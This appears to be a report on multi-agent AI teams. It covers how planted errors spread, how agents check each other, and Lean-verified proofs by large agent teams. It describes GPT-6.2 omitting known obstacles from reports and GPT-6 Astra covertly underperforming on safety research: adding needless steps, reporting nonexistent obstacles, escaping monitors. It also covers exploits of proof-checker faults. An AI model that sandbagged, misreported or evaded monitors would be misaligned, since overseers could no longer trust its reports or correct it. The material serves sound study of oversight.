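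The cheaper model also has to be good enough at the work. When Kim and colleagues tested teams on web search, GPT-5 coordinating GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%, compared with 34% when every agent ran GPT-5. GPT-5 nano coordinating GPT-5 workers scored 21%. Strong workers helped slightly more than a strong coordinator in all three model families.

The stronger model can also give guidance during the work instead of planning at the start. In a second arrangement that The Decoder describes, Sonnet 5 does the work and asks Fable 5 for advice about once per task. This gave 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. In another of Martin's experiments, Fable 5's initial ranking of ideas was negatively correlated with how well they worked. The benefit came from its later advice, because Sonnet 5 tended to keep pursuing small improvements without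 reconsidering its overall approach. These are one engineer's results, but they suggest that a parent agent should look at the work before it is finished.

### Which tasks gain from a team

The best predictor of a gain is whether the parts of a task can proceed separately. In Kim and colleagues' study, a single agent scored about 35% on both financial analysis and command-line work. A centralized team scored 81% higher than the single agent on financial analysis but 19% lower on command-line work. The 45% ceiling can't explain this difference, since the single-agent scores were almost the same. Research on a company divides into several lines of inquiry, whereas a command often depends on the result of the previous one. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the small number of tools in the command-line tests, which left little for a coordinator to organize.

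A large amount of reading is the next best sign that a task suits a team of agents, at least for cost, and Martin's two BrowseComp results show how much it can matter. A low single-agent score is also a sign, but the evidence for a particular threshold is weak.

It is harder to tell in advance how well a task divides. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score, but the scores are nearly the same for financial analysis (0.407), where teams had their largest gain over single agents, and Minecraft crafting (0.419), where they had their largest loss. The score also depends partly on how badly teams did on the benchmark, so it can't independently predict their performance. For a task that will recur many times, it is safer to run a single agent and a team on the same sample, with the same budget and standard of checking, and count each one's failures.

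Almost all of this evidence comes from teams with at most one layer of delegation. Kim and colleagues' coordinators directed three workers that created no agents of their own, Abrams's team had the same structure, and the agents in the bug search were peers with no parent agent. A large gain in one of these tests is a reason to give a task to several agents, but it is not a reason to let those agents delegate it further.

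## Experiments on how errors spread and whether other agents catch them

Success rates show whether a team did better than a single agent, but not what happened to a particular mistake. To trace one, researchers can plant a known error in one agent and record which other agents adopt it. *From Spark to Fire*, published in March 2026, did this with small teams built on six common agent frameworks, then tested a way to stop the spread.

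### A model of how a planted error spreads

The first experiment used a random codeword in place of an error, so software could find every copy by exact match. The researchers planted it in a group of five agents, let them exchange messages for five rounds, and counted how many repeated it. They ran 20 trials for each network shape.

They describe the spread with an equation for each agent. Let *s* be the chance that the agent holds the error in the current round, and *s*ⱼ the same chance for each agent *j* whose messages it reads. Its chance in the next round is

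(1 − *δ*)*s* + (1 − *s*)[1 − ∏(1 − *βs*ⱼ)].

Here *δ* is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it, and *β* is the chance that a message containing the error persuades its reader. The first term covers an agent that already holds the error and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet. ∏ is the chance that none of the messages it reads persuades it, so the bracket is the chance that at least one does. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, the fitted *β* was 0.37. At that value, one agent with the error persuades a given reader 37% of the time, and four together do so 84% of the time.

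While few agents hold the error, it grows if

*βρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ*, the spectral radius, measures how densely messages connect the agents. It is 4 when five agents all read one another, and 2 when a hub exchanges messages with four workers. For the earlier 85-agent tree, with messages passing both ways between parents and children, it is about 3.2. If all 85 agents read one another, it would be 84. The model therefore implies that an error takes hold much less easily in a tree than in an open discussion of the same size.

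The condition has limited use. The fitted *δ* was close to zero for every shape, so almost any two-way network meets it. It also makes the wrong prediction for a one-way chain, where *ρ* is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent. The condition implies that an error in such a chain should not grow, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. This is because the condition describes self-reinforcing growth, while an error can spread along a chain if each agent takes it up just once.

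The equation follows the measured curves closely, but this is weak evidence because the researchers fitted two numbers to four data points for each shape. A meaningless codeword also gives an agent nothing to disagree with. In later runs that used false claims instead of a codeword, the fitted *δ* was still at most 0.1, which suggests that agents seldom dropped a claim once they had adopted it.

### What a hub does to an error

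For the main test, the researchers put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the standing instructions of one agent in a team of three or four. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and in the sixth, 89% of agents did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the spread. In chains, the error moved one step at a time. In teams with a hub, it spread to all the workers once the hub had adopted it. Where all agents shared one conversation, it reached everyone within three steps. These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary mistakes, because models learn in training to follow their standing instructions.

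The researchers also varied where the error began in two frameworks with a hub, LangGraph and CrewAI. An error that began at the hub reached every agent, while one that began with a worker had an average infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a central coordinator contains errors (their amplification figures were 4.4 with a coordinator and 17.2 without), but the hub had a different role in each case. Kim and colleagues' coordinator received the workers' outputs and could reject a bad one before it spread. In the planted-error test, the hub started with the bad information and passed it down to workers that had no better source. A parent agent can filter its children's mistakes, but it also passes on its own mistakes in every brief, which is another reason to check the root's plan.

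The planted-error results are weaker evidence that the hub filters errors than that errors spread. In a team of four, a single worker holding the error is already 25% of the agents. If the infection rates are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the study, then not even the worker with the planted notice relied on it in at least 61% of the LangGraph runs and 36% of the CrewAI runs, so the hub may have had little to filter.

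The study also measured how much contaminated work had piled up before a correction arrived. The amount was 1.0 rounds for a correction at step 2 and 3.9 rounds for one at step 6. This shows how much work might need redoing, but not how much harder a late correction is to make.

### Wording, and a way to stop the spread

The wording of a false claim mattered more than the shape of the network. In a third experiment, the researchers inserted one false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the team's final result. It rarely did when stated plainly, although in one setting it affected the result 46.7% of the time. When the message presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Presenting it as an urgent security fix was almost as effective. The agents could often resist a plain false claim, but seldom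 one that seemed to carry authority, as a parent agent's instructions do by design.

The defense is a program that sits between the agents and reads their messages. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that the record supports and sends back those that contradict it, along with the evidence. It handles the remaining, uncertain claims in one of three modes. The fastest passes them on with a warning label, the middle one investigates those from hubs, and the strictest investigates all of them. The table compares these modes with two alternatives, with results averaged over three frameworks and all three wordings.

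| Defense | Results free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, a filter for whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim check, uncertain claims labeled | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim check, hubs investigated | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim check, everything investigated | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

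AGrail shows why detection alone is a poor measure of a checker. It kept most results clean, but only 11% were both clean and usable, because it replaced whole messages it flagged as unsafe and the agents often couldn't finish their tasks without them. Rejecting individual claims instead of whole messages did much less damage.

Investigating everything used almost twice as many tokens as investigating only hubs, for a gain of one or two points on average. The hub checks helped much more in LangGraph, which has a hub and so most resembles a parent with its children. There they raised the share of clean results from 58% to 86% against claims presented as company policy.

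Blocking bad claims was essential. When the program examined every claim but didn't send bad ones back, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defense. The program also had a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it would probably do worse on work where nobody has collected the relevant facts in advance.

### Chains in which errors shrink

Experiments with planted errors show how far a mistake can spread, but agents also correct mistakes without being told to. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured this in chains of two or three agents. The first agent answered a question on one of ten topics, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The experiment included 250 runs for each chain length.

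Software scored each answer by first splitting it into single claims. It compared each claim with a set of reference facts, asked a language model whether the claim had support, and combined the two results into a number from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The answer's score is the average over its claims, not the share of claims that are false. The study reports factual accuracy separately.

In the three-agent chains, the average score fell 36%, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues conclude that later agents remove unsupported claims but also lose some correct detail.

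However, the models seem to have worked in the same order in all of these runs. GPT-5.3's average score matches that of the first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches that of the third agents. The fall could therefore come from differences between the models rather than from corrections. The ranking that puts Llama 3 first for reliability could also come from the models' positions in the chain.

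A smaller comparison in the same study varied the order of the models and gives a better estimate. Three-agent chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.418 when GPT-5.3 answered first. This compares GPT-5.3 with itself, and the score is about a fifth lower, so the corrections seem real but smaller than the headline figure suggests. Factual accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions, so the lost detail in the main runs may be due more to Llama 3 than to revision.

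The last model in a chain had the most influence on the result. Chains ending with Llama 3 scored 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.286 and 0.304. In a tree of agents, the root writes the final answer, so using a cheaper model for the root may be a mistake.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4% and dropped 11.4%, but left 21.3% as wrong as before and made 7.3% worse. Claims got worse more often at the first handoff (8.9%) than at the second (5.6%). Deleting a doubtful claim improves the score, but in a task like the authentication audit, deleting a finding could mean missing a vulnerability.

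A single agent with access to retrieved documents had higher factual accuracy than the three-agent chain, at 0.798 or 0.815 depending on the table. Access to sources may therefore improve factual accuracy more than adding two agents does. The study's design also includes chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but the paper reports no results for them.

Errors probably shrank here but spread in *From Spark to Fire* because the later agents here could compare what they read with what they had learned in training. A model learns about photosynthesis in training, but it has nothing to compare with an outdated notice about a project's data source. Much of what a parent agent tells its children is also missing from their training, such as which folders matter or what the user asked for an hour ago.

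### Scattered facts and mistaken majorities

Even when the agents have all the right information between them, they may not use it. The clearest example is Anthropic's earlier test, in which the facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option. For most models, the group did far worse than a single agent with all the facts. Each model went through 400 discussions, so chance explains little of the gap. Anthropic compares the result to research on human groups, where discussion settles on what everyone already knows, and facts known to only one person never come up or get dropped once a consensus has formed.

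In that test, agents gave a lone source too little weight. A companion test measured whether an agent would give an unreliable source too much. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

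Anthropic points out that making agents more skeptical in general would help with one fault and worsen the other. The scout test also has a bearing on how a parent should divide work, because the parent can notice contradictions only where its children's assignments overlap. If each child reads a different set of files, which is the most efficient way to divide the work, no report can contradict another.

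Agents can also give up a right answer because others disagree. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes a version of a classic psychology experiment in which a person says which line matches another in length after hearing a group give the wrong answer. The models were always right when answering alone. After reading that other participants had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, and did so more often when the prompt called the others "scientists" or "judges" than when it called them "kids" or "chatbots".

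*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), by the same research group, studied this effect in larger simulated populations, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. A pull toward the majority and the model's own bias toward one side explained what each agent did. Groups could settle on a misaligned position even when each agent was aligned by itself. The study used opinions rather than questions of fact, so the result is less relevant to an audit than the test with the lines.

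Child agents that work separately never see each other's answers, which protects them from this kind of pressure. The parent does see the answers, and it may treat agreement among its children as stronger evidence than it is. Copies of one model often make the same choice for no good reason. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

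### How well models check each other's work

A parent can also assign an agent to check another's output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied how often such checkers accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge.

One study measured a checker's value by assuming that the solver retries until the checker accepts an answer. The gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's usual accuracy. Suppose the solver is right 70% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 14 points. If it accepts 80% of wrong answers instead, only 72% of accepted answers are right, and the checking is hardly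 worth doing. In a trial with 144 solver-checker pairs and up to ten attempts per problem, this measure predicted the actual improvement well.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of a different model family. Stronger models were more accurate checkers overall, but they accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models, and slightly fewer from unrelated models. Gains were largest in mathematics and logic.

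Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves while solving. The errors that remain are ones the model has already missed. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families. All these models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for today's strongest models.

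A fresh context window does not remove the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each judgment took place in a new context, and nothing showed which model had written the answer. The analysis allowed for some models being lenient in general and for some errors being easier to miss. Even so, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. A parent that creates a new child on the same model to review another child's work therefore gets a less independent check than it may seem. (The nine AI judges mentioned earlier, worth only two independent votes, show that even a mix of model families can share many errors.)

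Missed errors and false alarms also trade off against each other. *From Spark to Fire* includes a small test of two programs that judged whether evidence supported claims, most of them taken from real agent conversations. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported. If those counts are right, GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted nine unsupported claims and rejected one of the eight supported ones. A small specialized model wrongly accepted only one unsupported claim but rejected half of the supported ones. Eight supported claims are far too few for precise rates, but the results show that a checker that misses almost no errors can still delay a lot of good work.

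### Checkers at every layer

Tests that combine recursion with checking at every layer are rare. For *The Over-Complication Anomaly*, an undergraduate thesis at Ohio State University, Mukkapati (2025) built such a system on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. An agent could split its task into at most three parts, to a maximum depth of four levels. Before a result went up to the parent agent, one checker looked for specific mistakes and another judged the result as a whole. Either could send the work back.

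The system scored higher than the plain model's published results on grade-school mathematics (90.9% against 86.2%) and on a set of hard expert questions (74.6% against 67.3%). It scored lower on MMLU (68.8% against 81%), a broad test that often needs only a recalled fact. If the published MMLU score is a fair baseline, the system gave wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions that the plain model answered correctly.

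Mukkapati suspects that the checkers raised false alarms about correct answers and that the rework then made them wrong, as in the formula for failed repairs and false alarms. Mukkapati did not count false alarms or test the system without its checkers, so unnecessary splitting could be just as responsible. The prompt for splitting tasks was also written for programming, not for multiple-choice questions. The thesis is weak evidence of how much checking helps in general, because it used a single run, an outside baseline and an old, cheap model. It does give an idea of the computation required, about 170 model calls per question.

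### Reports that leave out problems

Two of OpenAI's findings from November 2026 concern reports to people, but they are also important for trees of agents because a parent relies on its children's reports.

The GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes this as a result from two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. A child agent that reports on 58 files without mentioning six it couldn't open would be making this mistake.

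Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less work than it could on safety research and hid this. OpenAI's staff noticed it adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

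OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

A breakdown of this gap, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, shows why monitoring failed. Leaving out the runs in which Astra openly refused reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5. Leaving out those whose reasoning stated an intention to secretly hold back reduced it only to 4.7, so a monitor that caught every stated intention would have detected very little of the lost work. The gap fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI also removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief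 ethical doubt.

However, a monitor that flagged every doubt in safety research tasks would raise about 30 flags for each time Astra explicitly decided to hold back without telling the user. In OpenAI's own use of Codex, doubts appeared in 7.9% of the reasoning records for safety research, while Astra made such explicit decisions in 0.25% of the tasks. For capabilities research, the rate of explicit decisions was 0.11%.

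These rates are low for one agent, but the risk is higher across a tree of agents. If 85 agents each had a 0.25% chance of secretly holding back, and the chances were independent, at least one would do so in 19% of runs. This figure counts only explicit decisions to hold back, which accounted for a small part of the gap.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. Excessive caution is the simplest explanation, and an instruction to be careful did widen the gap by half. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training gave higher scores for secretly doing less than for either open refusal or full completion, but OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

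People noticed the behavior partly because they could compare models. One researcher's project on sabotage by AI models made no progress with Astra for days, but moved quickly after the researcher switched to another model. A parent agent whose children all run on the same model cannot make this comparison.

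## Deployments in mathematics, where software checks the result

A parent agent that delegates research or programming has to rely on reports that may leave out problems. In formal mathematics, a program can check every step of a child agent's work, so the parent doesn't have to trust the child's report. In 2026, AI companies used this kind of checking to run teams of dozens to thousands of agents on some of the hardest theorems.

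### How Lean accepts or rejects a step

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core is a small program, the kernel, which applies a fixed set of logical rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2*k* and 2*m*, is even, an author has to supply a number and prove that twice that number equals the sum. The kernel accepts a correct proof using *k* + *m* but rejects any supposed proof using *km*, because 2*km* does not generally equal 2*k* + 2*m*. Lean requires every step, including the obvious ones that a proof written for people skips, as Anthropic explains.

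An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the placeholder "sorry", and the file will still compile, with a warning. A single command lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, Van Doorn (2019) added another, from which any statement follows, to state theorems without proving them. Lean accepts every theorem in such a file, and a reader has to look at the axioms to see that the proofs are missing.

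An agent with a hard theorem can split it into smaller statements, prove the theorem on the assumption that they hold, and leave them to other agents. It gives those agents exact statements and gets back checked proofs, so nothing gets lost in a summary. Mistakes still waste time, but the kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, rejects any proof with an error in it. If an agent writes a false statement, nobody can prove it, and the theorem that depends on it stays unproved.

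Large proofs would be unreliable without software to check them. Anthropic's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was wrong.

### Eleven days with dozens of agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check it, seemed likely to take many years. Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, and Anthropic published the result in September.

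Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress at first, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), from DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform that solved this problem, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work.

Prove2Me kept a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. Agents used the graph to find statements that were ready to prove, so no agent had to remember the whole project. Statements and proofs were in separate files, which let agents work in parallel without editing the same text. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language so others could find and reuse it.

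According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking for one of the main intermediate theorems soon. But the agents built on a great deal of earlier human work, including Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and 106 files adapted from two other projects on Fermat's theorem.

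Agents wasted each other's time mainly through false statements, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. These reviews caught several errors but were not reliable. On the last morning, one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, a reviewer reconsidered a lemma after another agent objected, and found that it had canceled a term on the wrong side of an equation in its own argument. Such errors would be alarming in most deployments, but here the kernel checked the proofs, so the reviewers were there to save effort and did not have to guarantee the result.

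The platform's "Proved" label was provisional because Prove2Me checked each proof only against the statements it relied on, which would not by itself rule out two theorems that depend on each other. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project, set to fail if it contained a "sorry" or depended on any axiom beyond the standard three. They also ran two outside tools. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched a statement fixed in advance and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted everything.

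### 28.7 hours with 1,000 agents

In November, Anthropic published a second formalization, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe one lead agent and 999 helpers, each on its own virtual machine. (On a single shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.)

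| | September formalization | November formalization |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Mathematics supplied for the run | The final statement | The final statement, 59 milestones, the definitions they use, 47 proved lemmas and a one-sentence sketch of the route |

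The comparison makes the November team look better than it should, because that team started with much more. It had 59 milestones, which amount to the top layer of a decomposition, often the part where a mistake does the most damage, and 47 lemmas from the first formalization. Elapsed time fell by a factor of nine, but output also fell by a factor of three, so production was about three times as fast, with many more agents at work. Since the model, the tools, the number of agents and the starting material all changed together, it is impossible to tell from these two runs which change mattered most.

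The agents shared a code repository and an empty database. Anthropic told the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but gave no other advice on how to organize. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the lead created five tables in the database in the first ten minutes, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The lead then gave each of the 60 statements to a group of 16 or 17 agents.

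After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. Helpers judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten. The team proved all ten in about 70 minutes and returned to the harder ones. By then, helpers were increasingly creating and taking on subtasks without waiting for the lead.

The hardest part was a case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. Once nearly everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split any piece that was too large into smaller ones that others could prove in parallel, which produced a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished this part after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the final theorem 18 minutes later.

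The agents' estimates of difficulty were poor in both runs. In August, one step that an agent had expected to take weeks took just over two hours. The lead agent's early decision to set 47 statements aside worked because it was temporary. A parent agent that had dropped them permanently on its helpers' advice would have failed.

The ten levels were levels of subtasks, and no helper created another agent. Helpers added smaller statements to a shared list, and any free helper could take one, so the team was only one layer deep. The run is good evidence that deep decomposition can work when every piece has an exact test, but it provides little evidence about ten layers of agents creating other agents.

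### Safeguards around the agents

A proof checker does not stop an agent from misusing a computer while it works. In the November run, the sandboxes had no internet access and could reach only the model, the code repository and the database, through a gateway. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterward.

The sandbox limits the damage an action can do, the classifier can block the action, and the later review may find a harmful pattern in commands that looked harmless individually. Martin and colleagues consider no single layer sufficient to contain a team of agents. With 1,000 agents, a person could not have approved each command, so people made their decisions in advance, when they chose the permissions and set up the monitors. The harness also took over encouraging the lead, sending it 19 automatic reminders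 of the time left.

Monitors of agents' conduct may miss an agent that secretly does less than it can, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. The proof checker helps because such an agent could not pass off a missing proof as finished, though it could still leave a statement unproved.

### Finite simple groups and fluid motion

Fermat's theorem had a compact published proof to follow, but the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, was scattered over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Scientific American gives its length as about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days. They worked from the published arguments,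 which turned out to contain errors, most of them minor, so the software was checking the mathematicians' work as well as the agents'.

Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes another Axiom project, the formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages. Axiom says it imposed a partial hierarchy and let agents find tasks they could do in parallel. It says one of its Lean experts also taught the agents mathematical taste at first.

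The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and it was not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and began with easier related problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. OpenAI then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. In 88 hours they exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times the output of the September Fermat run.

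The check came later than in the Fermat runs, when another model spent 17 hours translating the finished argument into Lean. Unless the agents had checked pieces as they went, a mistaken lemma could have spread among them for days before formalization exposed it. That would have wasted work, but the wrong argument would still have failed at the end. Checking late also lets agents explore a new idea without writing out every trivial step of routes they will abandon.

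### Whether the statement is the right one

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one people intended. The mathematician John Baez describes a case in which someone had translated a problem posed by Paul Erdős into Lean incorrectly. The error allowed Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, to find a trivial, valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

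The danger is greater when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give Axiom's prover a problem in ordinary language, and the model translates it into Lean before proving it. A person then has to compare the translation with the original. Rute (2025), writing in a forum for Lean users, warns of contradictory assumptions placed just before a theorem. A proof that uses these assumptions is formally correct but worthless, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

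The human part of this work is small for Fermat's theorem, because the statement takes one line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. The agents also defined many advanced concepts, but nobody has to check that those definitions match the textbooks, because a faulty one can't weaken a final statement that doesn't mention it. A person can read the one line and leave the other 13 million lines to the software. Lean's leaderboard for AI systems divides the labor the same way, with people reviewing new problems and comparator checking the solutions automatically.

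Other theorems need much more reading. The classification of finite simple groups states that every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, all of which need definitions. If a definition picked out the wrong group, the theorem would probably be false and the proof would fail. If a definition were too broad, however, the theorem would be easier to prove and might establish very little. Software won't catch errors that weaken a theorem in this way.

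In the Navier–Stokes proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. This satisfies statements C and D of the official problem, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*. The proof does not address a fluid with no external force.

Even experts can disagree about whether a checked theorem is the announced one. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. After the release of the Lean code, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description accepts this form only if the solver also establishes further properties, and Woit says OpenAI has not done so. Rerunning Lean's kernel can't settle this dispute, because both sides can accept that the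 code is correct.

### Whether the checker is right

In July 2026, users found two faults in the Lean kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while it compiles, and according to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could use the fault Hulin found to get any theorem accepted. Comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from untrusted sources, was not vulnerable.

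The other fault was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and the flaw it used could also get past comparator, according to the notes for the next release. The independent checker nanoda had a different flaw, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof passed both checkers. In an account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report on July 28.

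An accidental error is very unlikely to trigger unrelated faults in two checkers at once. An agent that searches for anything the checkers will accept might find such a combination, as Kumar did. Agreement between two checkers is therefore strong evidence against accidental errors but weaker evidence against deliberate exploitation. This is another reason to monitor how agents behave even when a kernel checks their output.

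Some false proofs are easier to spot. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes one that uses a fault outside the kernel. When a program looked up one character at an enormously distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company combined the two results into a contradiction, from which Fermat's theorem follows in a few lines. Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof depended on a fourth axiom beyond the standard three, one that trusts the compiled code. Anthropic's September proof uses only the standard three, so it could not have used this trick.

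### Length, clarity and use

A correct proof can still be hard to learn from or maintain. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, called Anthropic's result extraordinary and considers such proofs robust enough to build on. Yet The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true, and the proof's 13 million lines have no comments to explain why.

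Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the September proof out of Mathlib, and published its answer. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Prove2Me let agents work without interfering with one another, and this duplication was one of the drawbacks. The named theorems are also proved only in the special cases needed for Fermat's theorem, so other mathematicians can't cite them as the general results.

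The proof also breaks easily when Lean is updated. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. Updating matters for correctness because the fixes for both July faults came out between those versions.

The sharpest contrast in length comes from the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that computer checks confirmed both.

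The long version is more than 220 times as long as the short one, but the kernel's result is the same for both. A person reading 500 lines an hour would need about four working weeks for the short version and about 17 years for the long one. Removing duplicates probably explains little of the reduction, since generated boilerplate and verbatim copies made up at most about two-fifths of the lines in the September Fermat proof. A much shorter proof more likely needs a better argument or better use of existing results.

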